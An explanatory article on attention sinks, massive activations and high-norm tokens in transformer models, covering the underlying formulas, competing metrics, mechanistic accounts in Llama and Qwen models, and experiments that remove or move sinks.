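# Attention sinks, massive activations and high-norm tokens in transformers

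## Attention, normalization and the three phenomena

A transformer is a type of neural network used in almost all current language models and many image models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or small square patches of an image), represents each one as a vector of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer includes attention, which lets a token draw information from other tokens in proportion to a set of weights.

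Trained transformers put a large share of their attention weights on a few tokens that carry little meaning, called attention sinks. In language models, the sink is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The vectors for these tokens often contain individual values thousands of times larger than normal, called massive activations. People who work on image models more often speak of high-norm tokens, whose whole vectors are far longer than the others. The three phenomena overlap a great deal but are not identical. Researchers disagree about how far they are side effects of the transformer's design and how far trained models depend on them.

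### The computation inside a layer

The argument depends on a few formulas, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives for Meta's Llama models. Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. Each of the $d$ positions in the vector is a channel. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, and every layer changes it twice, once through an attention block and once through a feed-forward block. Write $H_i$ for the table of all these vectors before block $i$, with one row per token. The block computes something from a rescaled copy of $H_i$ and adds the result back:

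$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

RMSNorm rescales every token's vector to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, and keeps its direction. (Its learned scale factors can be folded into the next weight matrix.) In a pre-norm model, each block normalizes its input and adds its output to the residual stream unnormalized. Older models such as BERT use post-norm, $H_{i+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(H_i + F_i(H_i))$, which rescales the stream after every block. Nothing rescales the stream in a pre-norm model, so it is the sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far. If one block adds a huge number to one channel, it stays there until another block subtracts it.

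When one channel holds a massive activation, RMSNorm shrinks the others to nearly zero, so the next block's input consists almost entirely of that channel. For example, a vector of 4,096 channels, each of size 0.2, has length 12.8, and RMSNorm scales every entry to size 1. If one channel is instead 2,600, the length rises to about 2,600, and RMSNorm scales that entry to about 64 and every other entry to about 0.005.

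The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors $\tilde H$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token, and then computes

$$Q = \tilde H W_Q,\quad K = \tilde H W_K,\quad V = \tilde H W_V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for a token is the sum of the values of all visible tokens, each multiplied by its weight. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

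The term $M$ is the causal mask. It is zero for a token's own position and all earlier ones, and minus infinity for all later ones, so no token can attend to those after it. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and it is the only one that every token can attend to. Many language models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in this position. BERT and the usual image transformers have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

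The feed-forward block handles each token separately. In Llama-style models it computes

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. The block therefore multiplies two linear readings of the same input by each other. Where both readings are large and positive, the output grows roughly with the square of the input.

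### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Softmax gives the token with score $s_j$ the weight $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Suppose a head attends over five tokens, one with a score of 6 and four with a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403.4 and $e^0$ is 1, the token with the higher score gets 403.4/407.4 of the attention, or about 99 percent, and the others get about a quarter of a percent each.

Without the high-scoring token, the four remaining scores are all 0, so each token gets 25 percent of the attention and the head adds the plain average of their values to the stream. Four scores of −50 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head whose query matches none of the keys must still distribute 100 percent of its attention. Its output can be near zero only if the values cancel, or if nearly all the weight lands on a token whose value is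 close to zero. In the five-token example, a sink with a value of zero cuts the output to about one hundredth of the average of the other four values.

A score of 6 is enough here because there are few other tokens. Against 4,000 tokens with a score of 0, the same sink would get only 9 percent of the attention, and it would need a score of about 12.9 to get 99 percent. For a head to stay inactive over long texts, the sink's score must be far above the others.

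In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) attributed sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, which means attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. They added that it goes to the first token because all later tokens can see it, so training can more easily turn it into a sink. The weights do have to sum to one, but this alone doesn't show that the spare attention must concentrate on one token. An even spread over many tokens also sums to one, and if their values point in unrelated directions, the average will be small as well. Experiments are needed to determine why training favors concentration over an even spread.

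### How the names arose

Researchers observed attention sinks before the term existed. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT, an early language model from Google, put over half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 on the separator token that closes each text segment, where an even spread would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues guessed that a head attends there as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when its usual function does not apply. Extreme values were discovered separately. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that disabling a few "outlier dimensions", less than 0.0001 percent of BERT's weights, badly degraded the model. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reported similar outliers, found while compressing models to 8-bit numbers. At 6.7 billion parameters, there were about 150,000 of them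 per sequence, all in six channels. The name "attention sink" dates from 2023, when Xiao and colleagues tried to run chat models on endless text and found that quality collapsed once the first tokens dropped out of the model's cache. In the same year, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described high-norm tokens in image models and added blank extra tokens, called registers, to take over their role. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the extreme values and linked them to the sinks. The first survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 200 studies. It reports that researchers began by exploiting sinks in 2023, turned to explaining them in 2024, and since 2025 have increasingly tried to eliminate them.

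### Definitions and metrics

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens, out of proportion to its content. In a plot of the attention matrix $A$, it appears as a vertical stripe, one column with high values in almost every row. Two conventions are in use for how high these values must be for a token to count as a sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that the first token receives over a sequence of $T$ tokens:

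$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}$$

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, and call the share of heads that pass, across all layers, the sink ratio. With $T = 64$, the ratio is 99 percent for the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 77 percent for GPT2-XL. Uniform attention would give the first token an $\alpha_1$ of about 0.07 at that length, so the threshold is roughly four times the neutral level. They say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The ratio also tends to fall as sequences get longer, so they hold the length fixed. A sink ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold and sequence length.

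The other convention comes from An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. They add up the attention a token receives from the whole sequence and call the token an outlier if the total is more than $\tau$ times the average total:

$$\hat A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{i,j} > \tau\,\mu_A, \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}\hat A_j$$

with $\tau$ set to 1,000. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so the average $\mu_A$ is exactly 1 and the token needs a total above 1,000. No token in a sequence of 1,000 tokens or fewer can reach that, however strong the sink. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens it takes an average of nearly half of every token's attention, and in 4,096 tokens about a quarter. The survey by Su and colleagues repeats this formula and gives the same $\tau$ as its example. At the 64 tokens that Gu and colleagues use, it would find no sinks in any model.

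Both metrics use only attention weights, so they miss the part of the definition about content. Su and colleagues insist on that part, defining a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token gets and the little it contributes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls the vertical stripe "computationally ambiguous" for this reason, since tokens might attend to the sink because it holds something useful or because it is a safe place to attend when no update is needed. Telling the two apart requires the sink's value norm, which is the length of the vector it contributes. A no-op sink has a value near zero, so a head attending to it adds almost nothing, while a broadcast sink has a value of normal size and gives every token attending to it the same update. An and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors in LLaMA2-7B, and Gu and colleagues found the same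 in LLaMA3-8B, which fits the no-op reading for those two models.

A massive activation is an unusually large value in one channel of the residual stream at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median, a definition they call loose. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces roughly 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four qualify. In one case the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The fifth, 157, came close to qualifying. The massive values occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

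Massive activations differ from the "outlier features" that Dettmers and colleagues described. An outlier feature is a whole channel with magnitudes of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent or more of token positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained a massive activation. The BERT outliers probably belong with the outlier features, since Kovaleva and colleagues saw abnormal values in their dimensions at up to 95 percent of tokens. Much of the writing about "outliers" does not distinguish between the two.

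High-norm tokens are defined by the length of the whole vector. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, Darcet and colleagues found that about 2 percent of tokens had vectors about ten times longer than the rest. The lengths fell into two separate groups, so they picked a cutoff of 150 by hand and warned that it can differ between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead takes the longest 2 percent of tokens in each model. This makes models easier to compare, but it labels 2 percent of tokens high-norm even in a model where nothing stands out, so it cannot show that outliers exist.

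A large enough massive activation makes its token high-norm, because one huge entry dominates the length of the vector. But a high-norm token need not have a massive activation, since a vector can also be long because many channels are moderately large. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) treats the high-norm tokens of image models and the sinks of language models as one tendency. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in many of the image transformers they examined, again in fixed channels, but on patches that vary from image to image.

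### What "artifact" can mean

The literature often calls these effects artifacts. The word can carry three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

There is good evidence that a sink token's content does not explain the attention it gets, at least for first-token sinks in language models. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, and the model still attended heavily to them. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of text and still measured a sink ratio of 91 percent.

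"Artifact" can mean that the effect depends on a design choice, so that a transformer built differently would not show it. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with an attention function whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks formed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the co-occurrence of sinks and massive activations "largely an architectural artifact", and report that changing the normalization can suppress the massive activations and leave the sinks in place. Su and colleagues describe sinks as "not merely an architectural artifact" because sinks appear only after enough training on enough data. I see no real conflict between these statements, since a design choice and sufficient training can both be necessary.

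Calling an effect an "artifact" can also mean that it does nothing for the model. This is by far the strongest of the three claims, and neither of the others implies it. Darcet and colleagues call their high-norm tokens "artifacts" throughout, but argue that the model stores information about the whole image in them. Biologists call a structural by-product a spandrel, after Gould and Lewontin's *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), and a by-product can later acquire a use. A trained model may likewise come to rely on an effect that a differently designed model would not need.

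People who inspect models for safety need to know which of these claims holds, because they work from attention maps and activations. Clark and colleagues state the usual premise, that attention is "naturally interpretable" because a weight measures how much a word counts. Someone checking whether a model took account of a safety instruction at the start of its prompt might look at how much attention the opening tokens receive. They will see a lot of attention there whether or not the instruction had any effect. In the five-token example above, if the sink's value is zero, the 99 percent of attention on the sink contributes nothing, and the head's output comes entirely from the barely visible 1 percent.

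Deleting sink tokens from the analysis as noise risks discarding a real effect, because a broadcast sink adds an update to every token that attends to it. Massive activations also make activation vectors harder to compare. Two vectors that both have a value of 2,600 in the same channel, and ordinary-sized values elsewhere, have a cosine similarity above 0.999 even if they disagree in every other channel.

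## How a trained language model produces a massive activation and a sink

With the formulas in the previous section, we can follow a single token through a trained model and see where its massive activation comes from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this, mainly for Llama 2 7B, by comparing the values in the residual stream with the weights that produce them. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so a token passes through 64 blocks. The odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and the even-numbered ones are feed-forward blocks.

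The first token of a text starts out with ordinary values. At block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, a few of its channels jump to extreme values, which persist until block 62 removes them shortly before the end of the network. In the layers between, the token acts as an attention sink for many heads.

### Why the first token is different

Since the first token can attend only to itself, softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1, whatever the score. Queries and keys therefore have no effect at this position, and every head returns the token's own value. Write $W_O^{(i)}$ for the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $i$. The attention block then adds

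$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_i W_O^{(i)\top} W_V^{(i)\top}\,\tilde h_1 = W_{VO}^{\top}\,\tilde h_1$$

to the first token. The matrix $W_{VO}$ contains only weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A later token instead gets a mixture of the values of all tokens up to its own position, in proportions that vary with the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the early attention blocks can therefore turn the first token consistently toward one particular direction, the trigger direction, to which the feed-forward block at block 4 responds.

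A fixed linear map is only part of the explanation, because it sends different words to different outputs, and the same matrices also act on the share of attention that a later token places on itself. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the tokens about to become massive still differ from one another just before block 4 and become nearly identical only after it. So the early blocks only need to give all first tokens a shared component large enough for the next block to detect.

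Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, looked for that component. In their simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common axis, and otherwise point in random directions. A token that attends with weights $p_i$ then gets an output $c$ with an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

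For the first token, the sum and the length are both 1. Averaging shortens the output of every other token because the random parts partly cancel. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, so the length is 0.57.

Consistent with this effect, the average length of the first attention block's output in Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at a token 64 places along. But the 6 percent drop between the first two positions seems too small to identify the first token reliably by length alone. The vector's direction probably matters more than its length. After Peng and colleagues subtracted the output of one confounding head, the first tokens of different texts already formed a separate cluster inside the first feed-forward block. After two layers, the first token's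 vector pointed in nearly the same direction in all 1,024 test texts.

If this account is right, no token should stand out in a prompt that just repeats one token. Each position averages identical value vectors, so every position should get the output that normally only the first one gets. Gu and colleagues did find that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models on such prompts.

### Which tokens become massive

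Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens did not develop one in first position. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had stayed close to their random initial values. In these models, being first is therefore nearly enough to give a token a massive activation, provided that training has shaped its embedding.

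The BOS token makes little difference to sinks overall, at least in Llama models. Peng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with and without it on texts of up to 64 tokens, and measured the sink ratio with Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. Removing the token lowered the ratio over all layers from 93.7 to 89.4 percent. Excluding the first two layers, the ratio was about 95.4 percent with or without the token. The BOS token's embedding matters for sinks in the first two layers, but any first token works as well after that.

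Mistral 7B is an exception. Without its BOS token, the sink ratio falls from 87 to 2 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a stretch of recent text. They suggest that the BOS token soon falls outside this window, so the model never develops a sink based on position, but they have not tested this explanation. Training practice may also matter. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with BOS always in first position lose the sink when BOS is removed, while a model trained without BOS forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

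Periods and line breaks reach the trigger direction by a different route. RMSNorm has a learned scale factor for each channel, which the formula in the previous section folds into the next weight matrix. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of scale factors. Most of their length lies in the channels that the scaling enlarges, so they come out of the normalization unusually long, and several early heads make them attend mostly to themselves, whatever text precedes them. A period that attends mostly to itself gets an almost unmixed value, much as the first token does, and block 4 then amplifies it in the same way. (Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which a token in the middle of a text also became a sink once it could no longer attend to earlier ones.)

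This explanation does not account for why Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 2 7B only at the first period or line break of a text. A second period has the same embedding and, under this explanation, the same tendency to attend to itself.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, written as column vectors. The $i$-th unit of the feed-forward block computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top\tilde h)\,(u_i^\top\tilde h)$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ adds that number to channel $k$ after multiplying it by the entry $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}$. Suppose that SiLU returns its input nearly unchanged, as it does for large positive numbers. Then the output in channel $k$ is

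$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i^\top \tilde h)(u_i^\top \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, so doubling the input multiplies the output by four. A matrix and its transpose give the same quadratic form, so one can replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, which has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

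Every output channel has its own matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the channels with massive activations are the ones whose $U_k$ is exceptionally large, and matrices of that size occur only in the blocks where massive activations appear or disappear. For these channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. With $s$ as its unit eigenvector, the output reduces to

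$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

The weights show why a single eigenvalue dominates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ at certain units, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ also point in nearly the same direction. If we approximate this as $u_i = c\,g_i$, one such unit contributes $c\,W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}(g_i^\top\tilde h)^2$ to channel $k$, so the trigger direction is that of $g_i$. (If $g_i$ and $u_i$ were perpendicular, the symmetric matrix would have two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and no single direction would stand out.) Only the factor $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}$ depends on $k$, so all the channels to which this unit contributes strongly jump together, and the ratios between them are the same for every token. The measured activations show both patterns.

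The size of the effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between $s$ and $\tilde h$. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ and $s$ has length 1, so $s^\top\tilde h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The last step of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ instead, which must be a misprint, since the line above it has the square. With $d = 4096$ and a cosine of 0.5, the correct factor is 1,024 and the printed one is 32. The printed factor would also change sign with the cosine, unlike the correct one.

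For an input in a random direction, $d\cos^2\theta$ averages exactly 1. When $d$ is about 4,000, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets about a thousand times the output that a typical token gets from the same weights. A block can therefore produce a massive activation from a normalized vector that is the same length as any other.

### Does the derivation hold in other models?

Everything above assumes that SiLU barely changes its input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models by comparing the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU. In Llama 2 7B, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and SiLU preserves 81 percent of the length. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the similarity is 0.23, and SiLU preserves only 16 percent of the length. The assumption is roughly right for Llama 2 7B and poor for most of the other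 models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues presented the details as specific to Llama 2 7B, but they described the amplifier as common to all their models.

Mao and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can survive without the assumption. Suppose that one channel $c$ of the input has a large positive value $x$. The gate value and the up value of each unit then both grow in proportion to $x$. SiLU leaves the growing positive gate values almost as they are and sends the growing negative ones to zero. The units that remain give

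$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\; g_j^{(c)}>0} g_j^{(c)}\, u_j^{(c)}\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. If $x$ is large and negative, the units with negative gate weights remain instead. The output is massive in a few channels only if the columns $w_j$ with the largest coefficients have that shape.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the channel is 894. Mao and colleagues gave the model prompts of five random tokens. One prompt began with the Czech word "stejně", which had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and absolute values below 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. When the value in this channel is large, a single unit accounts for 99.98 percent of the summed squares of the coefficients, and that unit's column in $W_{\text{down}}$ has nearly the same shape as the massive activation.

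They then replaced the input with random numbers. The block produced a massive activation when the largest number was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or channel 1742. The trigger direction in this model seems to lie almost along a single axis. Mao and colleagues identified such a channel in all six models, and in three of them its value has to be strongly negative. In every model except Llama 3.2 1B, two or three units produce the massive activation together. These units have similarly shaped columns, so the massive channels still rise together.

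### From the early layers to the last ones

A pre-norm model does not rescale its residual stream, so the values that block 4 adds stay there. The middle blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the massive channels, so the values hardly change. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which roughly cancel the earlier ones.

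The table lists the blocks that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified in six models, along with the results of the vocabulary test. In a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, the share is 99.77 percent and the cancellation happens only in the last block.

| Model | Number of blocks | Massive activation appears at | Disappears at | Vocabulary items that become massive in first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
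| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 99.93% |

Massive activations always appear at even-numbered blocks, which are the feed-forward blocks, as the feed-forward account requires. The blocks that cancel them are not all feed-forward. Blocks 55, 79 and 95 are attention blocks, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does the cancelling alone. The quadratic form therefore describes how massive activations arise better than how they are cancelled.

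Cancelling the massive values lets the model's prediction depend on what the first token is. The model normalizes the stream once more before it predicts the next token. If the massive values were still there, the normalized vector would be almost the same for every first token, and the model would make nearly the same prediction after "The" as after "Once". Information about the token survives in the ordinary channels because the blocks only add to the stream, but the blocks that run while the massive values are present receive almost none of it.

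### What normalization does to a massive activation

Take a vector of 4,096 channels, with 2,000 in one channel, −1,000 in another, and values of about 1 in the remaining 4,094. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2000^2 + 1000^2 + 4094} \approx 2237$$

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/2237, or about 0.0286. The two massive channels become 57.2 and −28.6, and all the others become about 0.03. No entry can exceed $\sqrt d = 64$, however large the massive activation was.

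The normalized vector is sparse, since two channels hold 99.9 percent of its squared length. It is also nearly the same for different massive tokens, even if they differ in all the other 4,094 channels, because the ratio between their two massive channels is fixed. The absolute size of the massive channels matters little. If their values were 4,000 and −2,000 instead of 2,000 and −1,000, the two entries after normalization would still be 57.2 and −28.6.

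Later layers also have less effect on the vector's direction. Peng and colleagues show that when a small vector $\delta$ is added to a token's residual-stream vector $h$, the normalized vector changes only by the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $h$, scaled by $\sqrt d/\lVert h\rVert$. They use this to explain why the direction stays stable during training, but the same formula applies when $\delta$ is the output of a block. The scaling factor is about 1 for an ordinary token with values of about 1 and 0.0286 for the massive token in the example, so the same update rotates the massive token's vector about 35 times less.

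### How a constant vector becomes a sink

For the token in the example, only two rows of $W_K$ matter much to the key. Call them $r_a$ and $r_b$:

$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K^\top \tilde h \approx 57.2\,r_a - 28.6\,r_b$$

If the rows of $W_K$ have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the other 4,094 channels contribute a vector about 3 percent as long as the one from the two massive channels. Each head therefore has a nearly fixed key for massive tokens, regardless of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space, which has 128 dimensions in Llama 2 7B.

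Because the sink's key is fixed, training can shape $W_Q$ so that all ordinary queries in a head share a component along $k_{\text{sink}}$, which gives the sink a high score from all of them. As calculated in the previous section, a sink needs a lead of about 12.9 to get 99 percent of the attention over 4,000 tokens. The head divides dot products by $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$, so the lead before that division has to be about 146. In a head whose queries align better with the keys of ordinary tokens, the same massive token has no advantage and the attention follows the content. This is why a model with one massive activation can have sinks in most heads but not in others.

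The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence for the amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in one sink head and one ordinary head. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps neighbors together but distorts distances and angles, whereas attention depends on dot products. Their analysis also leaves out the position-dependent rotation that Llama applies to queries and keys. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that take in several kinds of input, provides separate evidence that the sink's key is low-dimensional. Setting only the key's dominant dimension to zero moved attention away from the sink in these models.

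### Why the sink's value is small

The sink token's value is nearly fixed for the same reason as its key. It is 57.2 times one row of $W_V$ minus 28.6 times another. RMSNorm gives massive and ordinary tokens vectors of the same length, so with typical rows in $W_V$ the sink's value would be about as long as other tokens' values. It is near zero only if the two rows are short or the weighted rows nearly cancel. The small values that An and colleagues and Gu and colleagues measured are therefore a separate property of the trained weights, and a head could have a strong sink without them.

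The first token also stands out in measurements of value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors of all other tokens in a head have roughly equal lengths, and that the first token needs separate treatment. In one head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that the BOS token's value vector was close to zero. Delimiters in that head had shorter value vectors than ordinary words, but longer than BOS's.

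A short derivation in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which concerns language models that generate text by diffusion, uses the triangle inequality to bound the head's output by these lengths:

$$\lVert o_i\rVert \le \sum_j A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

If 99 percent of the attention goes to a sink whose value vector is one fiftieth of the normal length, the output is at most 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3 percent of that length. Even so, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* warns against treating a small value vector as redundant. All the tokens that attend to the sink share its contribution, and rotating head outputs further toward it improved the studied models' performance.

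### One layer or several?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer, which it calls the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3 4B, the paper's main example, this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, the normalization before the feed-forward block makes the first token's vector much longer than the others, and the feed-forward block then enlarges it to hundreds of times its previous size.

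RMSNorm without learned scale factors could not do this, since it gives every token's vector the same length. The scale factors make the first token's vector longer than the others because it is concentrated in channels where the factors are large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include these factors in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so the two accounts describe much the same computation. The input's alignment with the trigger direction in their account corresponds to its gain in length from the scaling in the other.

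They mostly agree on the location as well. Block 14 in Qwen3 8B is the feed-forward block of layer 7, which is also the layer Shi and colleagues give. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shi and colleagues give layer 4, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues list both block 8, which is in that layer, and block 10, which is in the next. The papers disagree about Llama 3.1 8B, where the evidence favors layer 2. Shi and colleagues place the origin at layer 6, or layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* attributes the large values to the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers, Peng and colleagues also find them within two layers, and Mao and colleagues locate them in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama 8B.

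Shi and colleagues' own removal test is also evidence against the claim of a single origin. When they deleted the feed-forward block of the Massive Emergence Layer, the first token still developed a massive activation in the middle layers, although it faded in later layers. When they instead deleted the normalization before that block, the massive activation persisted at a smaller size. Most of the growth normally happens in this layer, but other parts of the network can start it.

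Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks arise because the first token collapses onto a fixed vector in this way, and not because of softmax. But softmax still explains why a head has to put its spare attention somewhere, while the fixed vector explains why the first token is such a convenient place for it.

### Whether the model needs this pathway

An analysis of weights can show that a pathway exists and that its parts fit together, but not that the sink would vanish without it, because the model may have other ways to produce one. Some sinks do not depend on a massive activation. The head with a BOS sink in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run. Shi and colleagues see a sink in the attention block of layer 7 in Qwen3 4B, before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with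 different normalization that had sinks without massive activations, but these models may have learned a substitute that Llama 2 7B lacks.

Mao and colleagues tested the connection inside a trained model, Llama 3.2 1B. They overwrote only channel 894 of the first token, just before the feed-forward block, and measured the sink in the next layer on ten sentences. Normally the channel has a value of about 8.8, and the first token gets 89 percent of the attention, averaged over heads. The share stayed near 89 percent when they set the channel to any value from −2.5 upward. At −7.5 and below, the massive activation was gone and the share was about 46 percent.

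This result shows that the channel has less control over the sink than Mao and colleagues claim. Ordinary tokens in their example had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and giving the first token a value in that range did not weaken its sink. The rest of the token's vector must be enough either to trigger the feed-forward block or to keep attention on the token in some other way. A strongly negative value removes the massive activation and about half of the attention on the first token, which still receives 46 percent. This is good evidence that the pathway contributes to the sink in that layer.

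## What happens when sinks are removed or moved in a trained model

Researchers test how much a model relies on its sink by intervening while it runs, without changing its weights. They delete or overwrite the sink, or try to create one somewhere else.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

As a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Keeping only the most recent tokens stops the cache from growing with the text, but Xiao and colleagues found that the model's predictions abruptly get much worse once the first tokens are dropped. They tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity (next-token prediction error; lower is better). Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks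 gave 5.60, so the meaning of those tokens hardly mattered.

The damage from removing the first tokens varies a lot between models. Without them, perplexity was 3,360 for Llama 2 7B and 460 for MPT-7B, but only 17.9 for Falcon-7B and 21.6 for Pythia-12B. Keeping just the first token lowered perplexity to about 12 for Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B. Keeping more tokens helped only Llama 2 7B, whose perplexity fell from 11.9 with one token to 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Meta adding the BOS token before cutting the training text into chunks, so that most chunks began with an arbitrary token and the model learned to use several early tokens as sinks.

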